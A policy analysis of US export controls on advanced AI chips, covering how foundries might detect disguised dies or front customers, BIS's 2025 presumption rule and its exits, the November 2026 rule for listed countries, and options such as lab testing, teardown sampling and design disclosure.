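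A foundry or an OSAT could make the declaration more reliable by burning the fuses itself and testing samples before shipment. Someone would first have to check that nothing in the circuit can bypass the fuses, which is demanding but much less work than figuring out what the whole chip does.

### Disguising the buyer instead

Using a false customer identity usually costs an evader less than disguising the die. SemiAnalysis put Sophgo's wafer orders at roughly $500 million. If added circuits had filled half of each die, the same computing power would have required about $500 million more in wafers, plus the extra design work. An intermediary charging a hypothetical 10% commission would have cost $50 million without slowing the chip.

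A front company is also easier to replace than a disguised chip design. Someone can register a new company within weeks, though building one with a convincing history takes longer. Redesigning a chip typically takes a year or more and requires new masks. The same front can order several different designs, but a disguise has to be worked into each one.

Unlike a technical disguise, a front company needs employees, bank accounts and suppliers. These may leave records, and the people involved may talk to investigators. A front company also does nothing to hide the circuit, so a foundry that counted the multipliers in every large layout could question an order for an undisguised accelerator, whatever name was on it.

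If foundries check only company records, an evader wastes money by disguising the die. If they also inspect layouts, the evader needs both a false identity and a disguise, and the disguises that hide arithmetic well sacrifice the most performance. Splitting and reversible limits are cheap enough to combine with a front company. Lee describes such a combination, in which a paper company orders chips below the transistor limit.

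A rough count of the multipliers on each die, combined with the packager's count of dies, would expose most of the cheap disguises. The foundry would not have to defeat logic locking or reconstruct a split design. To pass both checks, an evader would have to give up much of the chip's performance or pay for a lot of extra silicon.

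## From measuring the die to vetting the designer: the signals as legal tests

In 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told foundries to be suspicious of certain orders. In 2025, it told them to treat every advanced logic chip as controlled until someone vouched for it. Since November 2026, it has refused technical evidence about chips from designers in many countries. BIS has never required foundries to count the multipliers in a customer's layout.

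### The presumption and its three exits

Before 2025, a foundry could accept a customer's performance figures unless a red flag appeared. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2025 rule reversed this by presuming that logic chips made at 16/14 nanometres or below are controlled data-centre products. The presumption mainly affects chips going from a foundry to a designer or packager, and does not cover finished computers.

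It also determines only how the foundry classifies the chip. Whether a shipment needs a licence depends on its destination and on whether the recipient or its parent is headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country.

The rule gave foundries three ways out of the presumption.

| Exit | Who vouches | For what | Why BIS accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | An approved or authorised designer | The chip's TPP and performance density | BIS has vetted approved designers; authorised ones are in cooperating countries and the foundry reports on them |
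| Foundry | The foundry, if it packages the chip outside China and other arms-embargoed destinations | The transistor total of the finished package, and the absence of HBM where the higher limits apply | The foundry has handled every die in the package |
| OSAT | A packaging company on BIS's approved list | The same | BIS has vetted the company |

Under the designer exit, the foundry relies on a datasheet or other attestation from the designer, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff explains. The designer's approval therefore doesn't exempt a chip from control. Nvidia is an approved designer, but its H100 is still controlled because Nvidia's own figures for the chip exceed the limits.

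The original list of approved designers had 33 companies. Besides the large chip firms, it included Boeing, Raytheon and the payments company Block, which designs Bitcoin-mining chips. An interagency committee considers an applicant's compliance record, its history of buying advanced chips, its ownership and its ability to prevent diversion. Companies with a headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed destination cannot apply. BIS excluded them because it thought they might come under heavy pressure to give foundries false information.

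Authorised status requires much less. A designer only needs to have its headquarters and ultimate parent in acceptable countries and agree to supply information that the foundry passes to BIS. It does not have to apply until a deadline that BIS has since moved. This is the weakest of the exits, because the designer vouches for its own chip and only the foundry has checked the designer.

A foundry or OSAT company can rebut the presumption that a chip is an advanced AI chip without anyone vouching for the chip's performance. BIS thought a package below the transistor limit was "very unlikely" to be an advanced AI chip, but Groq's first accelerator is an exception.

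Lee counts 24 approved OSATs, six of them South Korean. Several of the 24, including TSMC, Samsung and Intel, are also foundries. The original list included HT Micron of Brazil and KESM of Malaysia, and BIS now considers both countries to have a higher than normal risk of diversion.

### Screening compared with presumption

Controlled chips are probably a small share of the designs that foundries receive, and this affects how much a test can prove. In an invented example, foundries receive 1,000 advanced designs in a year, of which 2% are controlled. A test catches 95% of the controlled designs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

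- 19 of the 20 controlled designs are flagged
- 98 of the 980 harmless designs are flagged
- 19 ÷ (19 + 98) ≈ 16% of flagged designs are controlled

A foundry that refused every flagged order would turn away about five harmless designs for each controlled one. The test is much better at clearing designs. Of the 883 it doesn't flag, only one is controlled, or about 0.1%.

Under screening, the 883 designs ship and the foundry investigates the other 117. A presumption that customers can rebut by passing the same test also releases 883 designs and holds 117. The two approaches differ when the test is inconclusive, for example because a packager will not attest to the total. If this happens with 100 designs, screening releases them unless something else looks wrong, whereas a presumption holds them all. An evader can therefore gain from withholding information under screening but not under a presumption.

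The price is that honest designers have to supply proof, and some will be unable to.

If a second test had the same error rates and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, it would narrow the 117 flagged designs to about 28, roughly 65% of them controlled. Under the 2025 rule, the licence application is the closest thing to a second test, because BIS officials can consider evidence other than the foundry's transistor count.

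The error rates of the real transistor test are unknown but likely worse than those in the example, because the count flags ordinary laptop processors and can miss controlled accelerators.

### A longer deadline and an unclear rule

BIS originally planned to tighten the rules for authorised status on 13 April 2026. After that date, a designer would have to apply for approval, and its authorised status would end 180 days after it applied. BIS's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved the date to 31 December to give companies more time to apply and officials more time to process applications. BIS estimated that the extension would result in 20 more approved designers.

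A company that applies on the last day can stay authorised until 29 June 2027. The extra time is reasonable for honest designers, who could otherwise need a licence just because the agency was slow. But it also prolongs the easiest way around the controls. Until the end of 2026, a front customer in Taiwan that hides its Chinese backer can qualify without US government review.

Meanwhile, companies were unsure which rules still applied. BIS had announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide. That rule and the foundry rule came out a day apart and depended on each other. The foundry rule referred to the worldwide licence requirement and amended exceptions that the AI Diffusion Rule had created. Morrison Foerster describes uncertainty about which parts remained valid, including those that only restated older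 guidance.

One unclear point was whether a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary needed a licence. BIS confirmed in 2026 guidance that it did, according to an article on the legal site Mondaq, which dates the requirement to November 2023. The Taipei Times reported that the government moved against exports of finished chips, such as Nvidia's, to these subsidiaries in June, about a week before Senators Banks and Kim raised the issue of contract manufacturing.

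The senators had identified a separate problem. A licence requirement for subsidiaries applies only to chips that someone has classified as controlled. Even if a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary openly ordered a die from a foundry, a low transistor count would still exempt the die from the presumption.

Members of Congress also complained that the status of the foundry rule was unclear. Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports a House member's call for the government to enforce it. A foundry still had reason to follow the rule, because BIS had not withdrawn it and was still amending it in April. But the rule's presumption won't deter customers who think the agency has lost interest in it.

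### The November rule and its country scope

The November 2026 rule kept the presumption but removed ways to overcome it. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's summary, the change affects designers in "destinations which face a license requirement" for advanced chips. It therefore applies to more than Chinese designers, though press reports mostly describe it as a measure against them.

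BIS's country group D:1 contains countries that raise national-security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile-technology concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo. China and Russia are in all three. Lee reports that the foundry and OSAT exits are no longer available if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in one of these groups or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. This fits the official summary, which now applies the licence requirement to the same groups and five countries. Morrison Foerster also confirms that both the designer's location and its parent's headquarters matter.

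The 2023 licence requirement did not cover countries in these groups that also belonged to certain groups of US partners, such as Israel, which is in D:4. Lee's list omits this exception, but Morrison Foerster describes the new rule as restoring the earlier requirement, so it probably still applies. The Commerce Department can add countries, and it is taking comments on the rule until 19 January 2027.

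The table shows what remains open to four kinds of designer.

| Designer | Can it become approved? | Can it be authorised? | Are the foundry and OSAT exits open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company in China, or with a Chinese parent | No | No | No |
| Singaporean company with no Chinese parent | Yes | No, because Singapore is not in the qualifying groups | No |
| Taiwanese or Japanese company | Yes | Yes, but only as an applicant after 31 December 2026 | Yes |
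| Taiwanese front customer with a hidden Chinese backer | Only if the deception survives BIS's review | Not lawfully, but it can pass as one | Not if a Chinese company secretly owns it, but the foundry may not know |

So an openly Chinese designer now needs a licence for any chip it orders at 16 nanometres or below if the presumption applies, whatever the die's size.

### What happened to orders

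TSMC immediately halted affected work at 16 nanometres and below. iNews24 (2026), a South Korean news site, relays a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung both told Chinese customers they would suspend some shipments until US licences arrived. The report named two of Samsung's Chinese customers, ByteDance and Kunlun, the AI chip unit of the search company Baidu. Neither customer has lost all its supply, and the scale of the suspension is unconfirmed.

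Until 19 November, some Chinese designers of AI chips still had access to TSMC's 7-nanometre process, according to a source quoted in a Reuters story published by The Straits Times. Reuters could not verify the arrangements. This access isn't in itself evidence of cheating. A 7-nanometre die of 260 mm² with the performance density of Nvidia's A100 would have a TPP of about 1,570, just outside 3A090, and the area formula would give it about 24 billion transistors. A Chinese company could have ordered such a chip lawfully and truthfully, provided each package contained only one die.

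The rule also affects products that have little to do with AI. In *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers after U.S. export rules*, Morales (2026) warns of effects on phone, television and car chips, and notes that the 16- and 14-nanometre nodes are a decade old. Phone processors have used smaller nodes for years, so almost any recent Chinese design will fall under the presumption.

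To use the closed route, the foundry or OSAT had to establish the package's transistor total, not its use, though some coverage describes the route as an exemption for chips with non-AI uses. Many phone processors passed because they had few enough transistors. A Chinese designer of one of these processors now has to ask for a licence.

An industry source quoted in the Financial Times report thought the US government would probably license consumer phone chips, but that the delay could seriously disrupt production. Such a delay is a significant problem even if BIS eventually approves every application, because phone makers plan launches around fixed dates and cannot easily replace a processor late in development.

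Faisal (2026), in *TSMC and Samsung Pause Chip Shipments to China*, cites a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC has paused shipments to several Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviews compliance. If the report is right, some delays come from establishing who owns a customer, not only from the licence requirement.

### The case for vetting by headquarters

A die contains almost no evidence about who will receive it, but the location of the designer's headquarters provides some, though imperfect. The location is also easier to check than a circuit, and a foundry can check it without breaching a contract that forbids analysis of the layout.

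Licensing also moves the decision to BIS, which has more information. A foundry sees only its own orders, while BIS can compare applications involving several foundries and consult intelligence agencies. The official summary of the November rule gives this as the reason for the change, which is meant to provide oversight of companies that seek advanced manufacturing in third countries.

The value of that oversight depends on how well the technical test works against people who know about it. In the invented example, suppose all 20 controlled designs are among 200 from the listed countries. With the test as an exit, BIS would receive applications for 19 of the controlled designs and 18 harmless ones. Closing the exit would bring in the last controlled design and 162 more harmless ones, which is too much extra review to catch one design.

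But evaders can study a published transistor limit. If they learned to divide their chips into smaller dies or leave out HBM, the test might catch only 30% of controlled designs. It would then miss 14 of the 20, and closing the exit would bring all 14 to BIS. The 162 extra applications are much easier to justify when the test misses so many controlled designs.

BIS's older argument about pressure on Chinese companies is less helpful here. It explains why a foundry should not rely on a Chinese designer's own performance figures, but the foundry and OSAT exits never depended on those figures. To justify closing these exits, BIS needs to show that the transistor count misses too many chips or that someone can change the package after the count.

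### The case against

The November rule tests a customer's nationality, which is what a front company falsifies. A Chinese company that states its nationality can no longer have its chip cleared on technical grounds, even if the chip is harmless. A company that hides a Chinese owner behind a nominee in Taiwan or Japan apparently still can. The foundry may clear the company's die on a transistor count, or accept the company's own performance figures if it passes as an authorised designer.

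Anyone planning another scheme like Sophgo's now knows to use a company from an unlisted country. If half of the 20 controlled designs in the example moved to such companies, closing the exits for the listed countries would not affect those 10.

The rule can also miss a genuinely Taiwanese company that orders dies for a Chinese one under a secret contract. BIS expects foundries to look for direct and indirect control as well as ownership, but such a contract is hard for an outsider to find.

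Honest companies in the five added countries have a different complaint. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owner can avoid case-by-case licensing by becoming an approved designer, but one factor BIS considers is a long history of buying advanced chips, which a new company cannot have. The start-up may find it easier to move its headquarters to Japan. That would improve its legal position even though the chip and its designers would be the same.

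The November rule also has a commercial cost. The Semiconductor Industry Association told the Commerce Department in March 2025 that the US chip industry earned about 70% of its revenue from customers abroad and spent about a fifth of its revenue on research. These figures explain why American firms worry about foreign customers choosing suppliers outside US control, but they don't measure the cost of the rule, whose direct burden falls largely on Asian foundries and designers. Chinese designers in particular now have more reason to use SMIC, even if its process is worse or more expensive.

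Vetting customers by where they are headquartered is therefore most useful against companies that do not hide who they are. BIS could have kept a technical check as well and applied both to any new customer with a large order, wherever it was registered. This would have delayed new firms in Taiwan and Japan, but a front company would have had to falsify information for both checks.

### Independent testing of finished chips

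BIS already requires independent laboratory tests in one narrow case, exports to China of chips like Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X under its January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026). The rule covers only chips with memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it keeps a presumption of denial for Chinese companies' operations in most other countries.

Testing works well for a product like the H200, because Nvidia publishes its specifications and the laboratory can look for discrepancies. A chip from an unfamiliar designer is harder to test, because the laboratory needs the designer's firmware and software to run it, and the designer can supply versions that keep the clock slow or leave some units idle. Testing can therefore prove that such a chip exceeds a limit, but not that it complies.

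The foundry could supply the missing upper limit by calculating the die's maximum TPP from the layout. If the laboratory measured a TPP of 1,500 and the layout allowed 6,000, the designer would have to explain how it had disabled the rest and whether anyone could re-enable it.

A test of the finished product would also come too late to stop the first large batch, because a foundry normally ships production wafers before anyone has packaged them. Regulators could instead require a test of packaged prototypes before volume production, though this would add weeks or months to a new chip's schedule. Later samples would still need testing, because the customer could submit a prototype with one die and then put two in each production package.

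### Sampling by teardown

Teardowns do not depend on the customer's software. A regulator could choose designs at random, obtain finished products and check that the declared die is inside. Random choice matters because an evader who knows what makes an order look suspicious can avoid those signs.

Suppose, as another invented example, that a regulator examined a randomly chosen tenth of large designs from new customers every quarter. A front customer that shipped for two years would go through eight draws, and its chance of escaping all of them would be:

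0.9⁸ ≈ 43%

It would therefore have a 57% chance of being inspected during that time. That risk might deter a company that expected to stay in business, but a front set up for a single large order might accept it.

The front could also build a few real products to show the inspector. If it received a million dies, it could put 5,000 into servers with its own name on them and send the rest elsewhere. The regulator would therefore also have to use packaging records and sales invoices to compare the number of dies the front received with the number it sold in products. The front would struggle to explain 995,000 missing dies, whatever the teardown found.

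### Disclosure of the design to a regulator

A more intrusive option is for designers to give a regulator their netlist or source description, with the intended clock speed, before manufacture. The regulator's engineers could count the multipliers directly, which avoids most of the weaknesses of a transistor count. They could also recognise a design submitted to two foundries under two company names, which neither foundry could do alone.

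The regulator would need to know that the disclosed design was the one on the wafer. The foundry could run a layout-versus-schematic check against the disclosed netlist, or the designer could disclose the layout and both parties could compare signatures calculated from it. In the second case, the foundry would learn nothing about how the circuit works.

Designers would object strongly, and with good reason. A collection of the world's unreleased chip designs would be extremely valuable to spies and competitors, and foreign companies might not trust the US government to use it only for export control. Governments that buy foreign chips for their armed forces might refuse to let their suppliers take part. BIS would also have to hire many chip engineers, although software that finds repeated arithmetic blocks could reduce the work.

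An independent laboratory in a country that both sides trust could hold the file instead and report only a few figures, such as the number of multiply-accumulates per cycle, their bit length and the highest plausible clock rate. A foundry could limit disclosure further by requiring it only for large dies from designers without approved status. The regulator would receive a good estimate of performance without the design, but would still need ownership and shipping records to learn who would get the chips.
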